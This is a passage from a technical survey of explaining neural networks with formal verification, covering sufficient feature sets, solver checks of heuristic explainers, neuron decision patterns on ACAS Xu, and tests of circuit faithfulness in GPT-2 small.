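Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva use hitting sets to find the smallest explanation. Their procedure picks a small set of features and tests it with the solver. If the test fails, the solver returns a counterexample, and any sufficient set must include at least one of the features that changed. The next set to test is the smallest one that includes a feature from every list of changed features so far. For the applicant, holding W alone fails because the classifier rejects someone with work experience and nothing else, so the answer must include F, E or G. The procedure reaches {W, G} after all the single features and perhaps some pairs have failed. No smaller set is sufficient, because every smaller set misses at least one of the lists.

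Finding the smallest set often takes too long to justify the few features it saves. Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on twelve small datasets. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, subset-minimal sets averaged 11.4 features and took 0.06 seconds each to find, while the smallest sets averaged 9.4 features and took 2.9 seconds. On three datasets, the search for smallest sets did not finish within half an hour.

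Images were much harder. For networks of similar size that told two handwritten digits apart, a subset-minimal explanation contained on average 64 per cent of the 784 pixels and took 53 seconds to find. The search found no smallest explanation within an hour. When the algorithm went through the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, it dropped the top of the image and kept the bottom. This explanation was logically correct, but Ignatiev and colleagues concede that it would give some users no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. When the algorithm tried dropping the pixels far from the centre first, it produced a different but equally correct explanation.

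### VeriX

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the deletion algorithm to larger image networks, using the bounded definition and a better order. The system alters one pixel at a time, by setting it to zero or reversing its brightness, and records how much the network's confidence in its prediction drops. It then frees pixels in order from least to most sensitive. This ranking is itself a simple attribution, but a poor ranking can only make the explanation larger, not make the final claim false.

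At each step, a verifier called Marabou tries to prove that no change of up to ε in the freed pixels can alter the prediction. If it finds a counterexample, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation and saves the counterexample to show why that pixel matters. VeriX also keeps the pixel if Marabou returns "unknown". The explanation is therefore sufficient if the verifier is sound, but it is guaranteed to be minimal only if the verifier is also complete.

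Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε at 5 per cent of the brightness range, and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with ε at 0.5 per cent. These are the average sizes and times:

| Method | MNIST (784 pixels) | GTSRB (1,024 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX, sensitivity order | 181 pixels, 175 s | 357 pixels, 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294 pixels, 157 s | 384 pixels, 814 s |
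| VeriX, sensitivity order, incomplete verifier | 331 pixels, 106 s | 385 pixels, 858 s |

The small values of ε limit what these proofs establish. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.5 per cent is about one level, so the traffic-sign explanations cover only changes too faint to see. A proof with a larger ε covers larger changes, but to fewer pixels. For one image of a zero, every pixel was irrelevant at ε = 1 per cent, but more pixels had to stay fixed as ε increased.

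VeriX kept many dark background pixels in its explanations of digit predictions. For a handwritten 1, the saved counterexamples included inputs that the network classified as 8, 5 or 2, so the prediction depended partly on the absence of white in certain places. A heatmap that highlighted only the stroke would look more natural but would omit this dependence.

Wu and colleagues also ran VeriX on a network that helps an aircraft taxi. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline using a 27 × 54 pixel image from a camera on the wing. In one case it estimated 3.91 metres when the true distance was 3.94. With ε at 5 per cent, the explanations contained most of the visible centreline and the more distant line, plus an area at the bottom middle of the image where the centreline could have been. With ε at 3 per cent, computing an explanation took 115 seconds on average for a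 fully connected network and almost two and a half hours for a convolutional one. The largest network in the study, a traffic-sign classifier with 106,416 ReLU neurons, also took almost two and a half hours per image, using only the incomplete verifier.

### Testing heuristic explanations with a solver

The same solvers can check explanations from other tools, such as Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced two years after LIME. Anchors explains a prediction with a short rule such as "white and male, so income above $50,000". It tests candidate rules on samples and looks for one that nearly always preserves the prediction.

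Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested whether the features in heuristic explanations were enough to fix the prediction by having a solver search the whole input space for counterexamples. The models were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, rather than neural networks. In one example, a toy model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the heuristic method Anchors explained this with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad also fits the rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

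The solver's own explanation was that the animal has no feathers, milk, fins or legs, but has a backbone and a tail. These six features fix the prediction of "reptile" by elimination, because they push every other class's score below the lowest possible score for reptiles. The explanation therefore doesn't need to include whether the animal is venomous, which is the only feature in the model's reptile tree.

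Ignatiev's later overview adds SHAP to the results. The table gives the share of explanations that were not sufficient:

| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending (bad loans) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German (credit) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

Some of the rules Anchors produced were short because they left out features that mattered. On the German credit data, its rules averaged 2.2 features, while the smallest sufficient sets averaged 6.3.

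The test is harsh on LIME and SHAP, whose scores were never meant to guarantee sufficiency. It is fairer to Anchors, although that tool is designed to find rules that hold with high probability near one input. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that an anchor is defined as a rule under which changes to the other features do not matter, and a solver can check that.

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues tested the *precision* that Anchors reports for each rule, meaning the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction. They used small neural networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, so that a program could translate them into logical formulas and estimate the true share by counting solutions. For 300 inputs from each of three datasets, Anchors reported an average precision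 above 0.99. The estimates from counting were lower by an average of 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for income. Among inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps were still 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

Some of the gap may arise because counting gives every combination of feature values equal weight, whereas Anchors draws samples from a distribution. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested Anchors on decision trees with samples from the data and with uniform samples, and the rules Anchors produced were not both precise and short under either sampling method.

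### Can an irrelevant feature have a high Shapley value?

Sufficient sets also give a definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Because of the duality, this is the same as belonging to at least one contrastive set. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued that Shapley values conflict with this definition because they can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

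This happens in the admissions classifier. Consider an applicant with good grades and none of the other three features, whom the classifier rejects. The minimal sufficient sets are {W, F} and {W, E}: lacking work experience and not being a first-time applicant is enough for rejection, and so is lacking work experience and failing the exam. Grades are in neither set, so they are irrelevant. Now let the value v(S) be the share of applicants admitted when the features in S keep this applicant's values and the others take every combination equally often. The Shapley values are:

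| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | yes | −0.365 |
| First-time applicant | yes | −0.073 |
| Entrance exam | yes | −0.073 |
| Grades | no | +0.135 |

Grades have the second-largest score in absolute value, almost twice as large as the scores of two features that help force the rejection.

One reply is that the two methods are meant for different questions. Good grades do raise this applicant's chances when the other features are unknown, and the positive sign correctly shows that they counted against rejection. On this view the score is sound, and the mistake is to read it as a measure of what the decision depended on. This is a fair defence of the formula, but software that lists features in order of absolute score encourages users to make this mistake.

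Another reply is that the value function causes the conflict. Suppose v(S) is 1 if the feature set S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Work experience then scores 2/3, first-time status and the exam each score 1/6, and grades score 0. With this value function, irrelevant features always score zero, because adding one never makes an insufficient set sufficient, and relevant features always score above zero. The conflict therefore comes from the usual way of filling in missing features, and the Shapley formula can be kept. However, finding each value of v now requires a proof or a counterexample.

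### Size, multiplicity and unrealistic inputs

A list of 357 pixels is hard to read, even when a proof supports it. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) reports the general criticism that explanations of this kind can become too large to comprehend when there are many features. One remedy, which Gopinath and colleagues suggest as a fallback for large networks, is a guarantee that holds with at least a stated probability. For decision trees, *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* obtained sets that mostly averaged about seven features, give or take two.

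A prediction may also have many minimal sets. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes, and one Republican's prediction had 30 minimal sets, the smallest containing nine votes. Someone who sees only one of them can't conclude that the missing votes are irrelevant. One set is still enough to answer some practical questions. For example, if a sufficient set for a lender's decision does not include the applicant's sex, changing that entry alone cannot change the decision. Sex could still matter in combination with other changes if another minimal set includes it.

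An unbounded domain includes every combination of values, even impossible ones such as a census record of a husband who has never married. If the only counterexample is an impossible record, the algorithm keeps a feature that it could safely drop for real people. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* excludes impossible combinations, which gives shorter explanations. For example, if everyone with good grades has also passed the entrance exam, {F, E, G} shrinks to {F, G} for the applicant with all four features. The shorter set depends on this fact about applicants as well as on the classifier, so it does not mean that the classifier ignores the exam.

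For images, nobody knows how to write down which combinations of pixels are realistic. Considering only inputs within a small radius of a real image excludes most absurd inputs, but also ordinary variation, such as the same traffic sign seen from another angle.

### Sufficient sets of prototypes

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue that pixels are the wrong unit for explaining predictions to people. They work with networks that compare parts of an image with *prototypes*, internal representations of typical patches from the training images. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any part of the image, and each class score is a weighted sum of the activations. The usual explanation of a prediction shows the few prototypes with the highest activations.

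These explanations can fail in the same way as the rule about the pit viper. In an invented example, a network uses five prototypes to distinguish royal from emperor penguins. For one image, the prototypes' activations are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, and the network scores royal at 115 and emperor at 47. The explanation shows only the fourth prototype, a royal penguin's beak. But the fourth prototype is also the strongest for another image, with activations 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, which the network classifies as an emperor penguin.

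Soria and colleagues add prototypes in order of activation until the prediction is certain. No unlisted prototype can have a higher activation than the last one listed, so each addition narrows the range of possible activations for the rest. In the example, the royal beak has activation 8, so the others could be anywhere from 0 to 8, which is too wide a range to guarantee the prediction. The second prototype, an emperor's neck patch, has activation 3, so the rest can be at most 3. In the worst case for the prediction, royal then scores 95 and emperor 81, so the two prototypes are sufficient. Checking this takes only arithmetic on upper and lower bounds, with no solver.

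On real images the sets were much larger. Soria and colleagues trained networks on seven image collections, and on all but MNIST the explanations needed more than ten prototypes on average, with 25 for car models and 239 for bird species. Nearly all explanations that show only the top ten were therefore insufficient. Misclassified images needed more prototypes than correctly classified ones (for example, 141 compared with 12 for cars), so an unusually large explanation might indicate an error.

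Soria and colleagues also tried a more detailed version, which lists similarities between individual prototypes and parts of the image. On several image collections, its explanations contained thousands of items, which they concede is arguably too many for people to interpret or act on. Training also does not name the prototypes. The paper adds labels such as "royal beak" only to make the penguin example easier to follow.

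## Rules over neurons that provably fix the output

A sufficient feature set fixes some of a network's inputs at their values, while a rule such as "if neuron a is on and neuron b is off, the network predicts class 1" fixes the states of some of its neurons. A verifier can prove or refute the claim that either one guarantees the output. Very different inputs can put a neuron in the same state, so a rule over neurons can cover images with few pixels in common. But training doesn't label what each neuron represents, so a reader may not know what the rule is about.

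### Decision patterns

Gopinath and colleagues write such rules with *decision patterns*. A decision pattern σ marks some neurons as on and some as off, and leaves the rest free. An input X follows the pattern if every marked neuron is in its marked state. Let F be the network and P the postcondition, such as "class 1 has the highest score". The rule is valid if

for every input X: σ(X) implies P(F(X))

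The *support* of a pattern is the number of inputs in a dataset that follow it. A pattern is *minimal* if freeing any one of its neurons makes the rule false. Freeing a neuron can only add to the inputs that follow the pattern, so the shorter of two nested patterns has at least as much support.

### Input properties and layer properties

An *input property* is a valid rule whose pattern, if it marks a neuron, also marks every earlier neuron that feeds into that neuron. The inputs that follow such a pattern form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region.

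The proof goes layer by layer. A neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, so marking it on or off restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary. Each marked neuron outputs either zero or its weighted sum. A neuron in the second layer therefore also receives a weighted sum of the inputs, and marking it adds another flat boundary. The region is defined by a list of linear inequalities, one for each marked neuron.

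With few inputs, such a region is easy to read. For the two-neuron rule it is x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. For longer lists, Gopinath and colleagues use a linear programming solver to find a box inside the region, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. If x1 is between −0.5 and 0.5 and x2 is between −2 and −1, then x1 − x2 is at least 0.5 and x1 + x2 is at most −0.5, so this box lies inside the two-neuron rule's region. The box leaves out part of the region but is still a valid rule.

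Input properties usually cover few inputs, because they mark every neuron in the earlier layers and each mark can shrink the region further. In a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons, one rule for the digit 9 marked all 100 neurons and covered only one of 60,000 images. The best rule marked 11 neurons and covered 3,904 images of the digit 6.

A *layer property* marks neurons in only one layer. Many combinations of earlier neurons can lead to the same states in that layer. Each combination gives one convex region of inputs, and the layer property covers the union of these regions. In the same digit classifier, a learned rule for the digit 0 that marked six neurons in the seventh layer covered 5,333 images.

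Gopinath and colleagues warn that layers close to the output can give uninteresting rules. In the small network, for example, "if c is on, the network predicts class 1" is valid because c and d are never on together. This rule applies to every input that the network assigns to class 1, including (1, 0), which the two-neuron rule does not cover. But y1 is just c − d, so the rule does little more than restate the prediction.

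### Relaxing the pattern of one input

Their first algorithm finds an input property by starting from one input and freeing as many neurons as possible:

1. Run the network on the input and mark every neuron as on or off.
2. Ask a solver whether this full pattern guarantees the postcondition. If it does not, add the postcondition as an extra condition and stop. The network is linear within the pattern, so the region is still convex.
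3. Free the whole last layer and ask again. Continue backwards, one layer at a time, until the solver finds a counterexample.
4. Restore the marks in the layer that caused the failure, and free its neurons one by one wherever the proof still succeeds.

For the input (1, −1) in the small network, the full pattern is a on, b off, c on and d off. The solver proves the rule without c and d, but finds a counterexample when a and b are also free. It also finds one when only a or only b is free along with c and d, so the algorithm returns the rule "a on and b off".

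The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the largest layer. Trying every pattern would take exponentially many calls in the number of neurons. The resulting rule is minimal, but another starting input can give a different rule.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, obtain a region from a single solver call. The solver proves that the network cannot assign the input any other class. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a condition that covers more than this one input but still guarantees the class. For a model of heart-attack risk with 50 hidden neurons, this took 0.04 seconds per patient and typically gave 51 inequalities. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, it took about 10 seconds per image and typically gave 209 inequalities.

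These totals equal one inequality per hidden neuron plus one per rival class. The full on/off pattern of an input, with the postcondition added, would give the same number, so the two methods may be finding much the same regions. Removing the superfluous inequalities cut the heart-attack lists to as few as 3.8 inequalities on average, but it took 17 seconds per patient and timed out on the digit classifier. The inequalities can combine features, such as age and cholesterol, which a sufficient feature set cannot do.

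### Learning a pattern from data and proving it once

The second algorithm of Gopinath and colleagues uses data to guess a layer property and calls the solver only to check the guess:

1. Run the network on many inputs, and record the predicted class and the state of each neuron in one layer.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the class from these states. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a decision pattern.
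3. Discard every pattern that some input in the data contradicts, and sort the rest by support.
4. Give the patterns to the solver, starting with the one that has the most support.

Before the last step, the patterns are only likely invariants, like the output of Daikon. If the solver finds a counterexample, the algorithm strengthens the pattern. It first marks every other neuron in the layer that had the same state for all the supporting inputs, so the pattern still covers all of those inputs. If the proof still fails, it marks every neuron in the layer with its state for one supporting input, which may exclude most of the others. If that fails too, it discards the pattern.

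Unrepresentative data can lead to a rule with little support, but it cannot make a proved rule false.

### A rule for a collision-avoidance network

Gopinath and colleagues tested both kinds of property on one of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. It uses the distance, direction, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

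The decision trees took about 45 seconds per layer to train on 384,221 inputs. At layer 5, one pattern for "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 inputs, or 28 per cent of the data. The solver, Reluplex, proved a version of this rule within 5 minutes, after two rounds of strengthening. The count of 109,417 is for the pattern as the tree learned it, and the strengthened version may cover fewer.

Gopinath and colleagues also extracted input properties from this rule by adding the states of neurons in the earlier layers. They proved 3,600 of these properties, taking about a minute each on average. The proved properties corresponded to 5,532 inputs, or about 1.5 each.

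The layer-5 rule also covers unusually many inputs. For the other four advisories, no pattern learned at layer 5 covered more than 2,133 inputs, and the maximum for "weak left" was 120. The rule with the widest coverage therefore applies when the drone does not need to turn.

### What the domain experts confirmed

Gopinath and colleagues turned many of the input patterns into boxes and showed results to domain experts, who confirmed several properties. In one, the advisory is "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, within stated limits on the angles and speeds. In another, it is "strong left" when the other aircraft is 499 feet away and moving slowly, over a wide range of angles.

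The most readable result came from a layer-2 pattern for "clear of conflict". The program applied the deletion algorithm to one input, using the pattern in place of the prediction. It found that neither aircraft's speed matters when the other aircraft is 48,608 feet away, directly behind the drone and heading in nearly the opposite direction. This makes sense because the two aircraft are flying apart. The experts said the property was valid and new to them.

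Their agreement is evidence that the properties are sensible, but it does not prove that the network obeys them throughout each box. Some boxes came from patterns with high support that the solver could not prove within 12 hours.

### Splitting a proof in two

A layer property can also help prove a claim chosen in advance. Suppose A is a condition on the inputs, B is the required output, and σ is a pattern at a middle layer. If A implies σ and σ implies B, then A implies B. The proof that A implies σ involves only the layers up to the one with the pattern, and the proof that σ implies B can be reused for other claims about the same output.

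One claim about ACAS Xu was that the advisory is "clear of conflict" for every distance from 36,000 to 60,760 feet, within certain ranges of angle and speed. Proving this directly with Reluplex took 31 minutes. The data contained 195 inputs in these ranges with that advisory, and all of them followed the layer-5 pattern. Splitting the proof into two steps reduced the time to 7 minutes. Proving that the strengthened pattern guarantees the advisory took 5 minutes, and proving that every input in the claim follows the pattern took 2.

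The proof succeeded only after Gopinath and colleagues had fixed the on/off states of 48 of the 50 neurons in the layer. The other two neurons allow at most four combinations, so the rule describes nearly a single state of the layer. Fixing so many neurons helps a solver because it leaves fewer cases to consider, but the resulting list of 48 unlabeled neurons and their states doesn't show a person what the aircraft are doing.

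For two harder claims, no single pattern covered all the relevant data. Gopinath and colleagues divided the inputs into many regions and checked them in parallel. For one claim, the longest job took 2 hours 10 minutes, whereas Reluplex had failed to prove the claim directly in 12 hours. For the other, the longest job took 1 hour 30 minutes, compared with about 5 hours for a direct proof. These comparisons somewhat overstate the savings from splitting, because many jobs ran at once.

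Later work replaces the on/off pattern with a box of values. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021), a verifier first proves that every set of values inside a box at a middle layer leads to the required output. For a new claim, it computes bounds on the neurons only up to that layer. If the bounds fit inside the box, the proof is complete. As with learned patterns, the proof is sound regardless of how the box was found. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) models when reusing a proof this way saves time.

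### Prophecy and failed proofs

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the decision-tree method into a software tool. Its rules can use any threshold, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6", not just whether a neuron is on or off. On held-out data, the tool reports each rule's precision (how often its conclusion is true) and recall (the share of inputs with the stated outcome that the rule covers).

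These are three rules for a small convolutional digit classifier, all with 100 per cent precision on the training data:

| Conclusion | Conditions | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as 2 | 15 on/off states | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly classified as 5 | 12 thresholds | 100% | 78.2% |
| Misclassified | 7 thresholds | 80% | 30% |

The solver checks only that the network outputs the stated digit. It cannot check whether that digit is correct, because most possible images have no true label. The rule for 2 could therefore be proved and still have a test precision below 100 per cent, since some images that the network classifies as 2 may show another digit.

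The proof also covers fewer inputs than the rule. Prophecy takes the training images that meet the rule and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and of each neuron in the layer. It then uses Marabou to check only inputs within these ranges, with a separate query for each other digit.

The rule for the digit 5 took only 15 seconds, but it uses the last dense layer, which has ten neurons, apparently one per digit. It requires a high value for neuron 5 and limits the values of the others, so it comes close to restating the output.

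The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer with 32 neurons. Marabou proved that inputs in the ranges could not be classified as any digit from 4 to 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.

When a query fails or times out, Prophecy tries a smaller domain. It first fixes the layer's values to those of one training image, and if that is not enough, it fixes the pixels as well. The last attempt must succeed, because its domain is a single image whose classification is already known. A report that Prophecy has proved a rule therefore means little unless it also states the domain of the proof.

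### One pattern for a whole class

Verification research usually defines correct behaviour within a small box around a known image. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that such boxes around training images of handwritten digits covered none of the test images. The paper instead proposed a pattern for each digit, made up of neurons from all the hidden layers. The pattern includes a neuron if it has the same state for at least a share δ of that digit's training images.

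In a network with four layers of 256 neurons, 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 followed the pattern for 1 when δ was 1, but so did 8 images of other digits. With δ = 0.99, the pattern marks more neurons. 959 test images of a 1 (84 per cent) followed it, and no images of other digits did. Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that the network classifies every possible image that follows this pattern as a 1. They also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two different digits.

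They describe the pattern as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. It defines something the network classifies as 1, which a person might not call a 1. The pattern is also very long. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, applied the same method to this network and got a pattern that marked 745 of the 1,024 neurons.

Their aim was to shorten such patterns. One method frees neurons one at a time and calls the verifier after each. A second frees random groups of neurons. A third starts from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that the network misclassifies. It keeps the neurons whose states in these images differ from the pattern, and calls the verifier only at the end. These are the results for the digit 0:

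| Method | Neurons marked | Verifier calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

The shorter patterns cover more images, but even the shortest marks 480 neurons. On a network with 128 neurons that classifies breast tumours, the first method reduced the pattern for one class from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its coverage of the test data from 81 to 95 per cent. A person could inspect a list of 31 neurons, but the method does not show what any of them represents.

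### Rules that only data support

For larger networks, researchers have learned similar rules without proving them. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues used such rules to speed up a digit classifier with eight hidden layers. If an image met a rule at an early layer, the program returned the class the rule predicted and skipped the rest of the network. With rules that were at least 98 per cent accurate on validation images, this cut running time by 22 per cent and lowered accuracy from 99.43 to 99.03 per cent.

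*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) also builds rules from neuron thresholds. It collects the combinations of neurons that pass their thresholds for training inputs of a class and joins them with "or". Some of these neurons also pass their thresholds for inputs of other classes. According to the paper, the rule may include many conditions with little relevance to the model's classifications.

Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, an image classifier. No verifier could handle a network this large. In tests, the patterns rejected every adversarial image, but the attacks were designed only to change the prediction, not to follow the pattern as well. Geng and colleagues also showed that heatmaps computed with only the pattern's neurons looked nearly the same as the originals. This makes the patterns more plausible but does not prove that they guarantee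 a class.

The largest model in the Prophecy study was CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by finding the caption that matches it best. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman looked for rules that predict when CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks. They used 400 correctly classified images and 97 misclassified ones, with 263,168 neuron values for each image. They learned the rules in 81 seconds and did not try to prove them.

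The best rule for correct classifications used six thresholds and had 100 per cent precision on the training images, but only 67.0 per cent on the test images. The published figures imply that the test set had 149 images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly. Predicting "correct" for every image would have been right 67.1 per cent of the time, so the rule was no better than a constant guess. The rule for misclassifications had a precision of 36 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent of test images that CLIP misclassified.

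A second experiment produced separate rules for cars and trucks. The rule for correctly classified cars had a test precision of 59 per cent, against 34 per cent for images chosen at random. The neurons in this rule therefore carried some information, perhaps mainly about whether the image showed a car or a truck. With 263,168 values to choose from and only 348 training images, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate them perfectly by chance.

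## How circuits and feature labels are tested

In the ACAS Xu proof, a pattern over one layer fixed the states of 48 neurons without showing what any of them represented. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to supply that meaning. They look for parts of a network with a recognizable job, such as copying a name, and describe the algorithm those parts carry out together. They have done this in language models far larger than the networks in the proofs described so far, but they test their accounts with experiments on sampled inputs rather than with a verifier.

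### Circuits in a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of numbers called the *residual stream*. The vector starts as a code for the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. If x_i is the residual stream at layer i, an attention layer with heads h_i,1, h_i,2 and so on changes it to

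x_i + Σ_j h_i,j(x_i)

An *attention head* brings information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream, attending more strongly to some tokens than to others. Small feed-forward networks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) then process each token separately. At the end, the model turns the last token's stream into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

Since each component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the paths from one component's output to another's input. A *circuit* is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

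To run a circuit alone, researchers must replace the activation of every component outside it, which is called *patching*. The replacement may be zero, the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, or its activation on another input. Zero is an arbitrary choice because later components may rely on the usual average. The other two replacements remove only the information that varies across the reference set.

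### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a sentence with its indirect object. For example, if a sentence first mentions a trip to the store by Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues built the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

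Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output with *path patching*. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sends along one route with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If Mary's lead fell sharply, the route mattered. They found three main groups of heads:

- *Duplicate token heads* detect that John has already appeared, and pass on the position of the first John.
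- *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) use this signal to turn the next group's attention away from John.
- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues ran separate checks for each role. For example, when they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five outputs in over 95 per cent of samples, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

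The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two heads, called *negative name movers*, make the correct answer less likely. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, Mary's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be Mary's average lead when only the circuit C runs normally and the rest of the model M has average activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

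- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small, so the circuit and the model react alike to damage.
- *Minimality*: for every node v in the circuit, there is a set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance substantially.

Completeness matters when a model has redundant parts. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one leaves out half the mechanism. Disabling that circuit reveals the omission, because the model can still do the task.

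The indirect-object circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's lead, a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Every node passed the minimality test, although some changed the lead by only about 1 per cent.

Completeness is a claim about every subset of nodes, but there were too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. A search that chose nodes one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found a subset with a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's lead, which in verification terms is a counterexample.

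Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. But testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

The circuit also suggested that, if the model rules out John because his name is repeated, repeating Mary's name should make it prefer John more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred John 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence for the role of repetition, though the researchers concede that someone could have found the weakness without knowing the circuit.

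### Scores that change with the patch

The choice of patch can change a faithfulness score even in the small two-input network. Suppose a proposed circuit for class 1 leaves out neuron b. At (1, 0), y1 exceeds y2 by 0.6 in the full network. Patching b to zero raises the difference to 1.0, so the circuit keeps 167 per cent of the original difference. If b is instead patched with its value at (0, 1), the score is exactly 100 per cent. With its value at (4, 3), the score is −67 per cent, because the network now predicts class 2.

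Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in published work. They list six choices behind every score:

- the level of detail, such as heads or single neurons
- whether to patch nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions to patch
- whether to remove the original signal or restore it in a corrupted input
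- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The 87 per cent score for the indirect-object circuit came from patching nodes with averages and keeping the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where they were supposed to act. Patching edges instead of nodes gave a median well over 100 per cent, even though this method matches the proposed circuit most closely. Using activations from other sentences instead of averages lowered the scores, as did patching at every position. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

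The score also depended on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads over all sentences and then took a percentage. Taking a percentage for each sentence first gave substantially higher results. Scores for individual sentences varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many single sentences.

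Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program, so the true algorithm was not in doubt. One edge carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Patching this edge with zeros destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but patching it with activations from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods that patch from other inputs, but had scored them against the circuit for zeros, and the methods had appeared to fail. All three scored perfectly against the circuit found by patching from other inputs. Miller and colleagues do not conclude that either kind of patch is the right one.

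On this view, the patching method determines what a circuit is supposed to explain. Patching with zeros tests whether the circuit includes everything the model needs to produce a name, while patching with averages tests whether it explains how the model picks the right name once it is going to produce one. A faithfulness score is therefore incomplete without its patching method.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

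Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether published circuits have the properties that an ideal circuit should have. They used three tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to perform better.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is patched out, the remaining model's performance has no statistical relation to the original model's.
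- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

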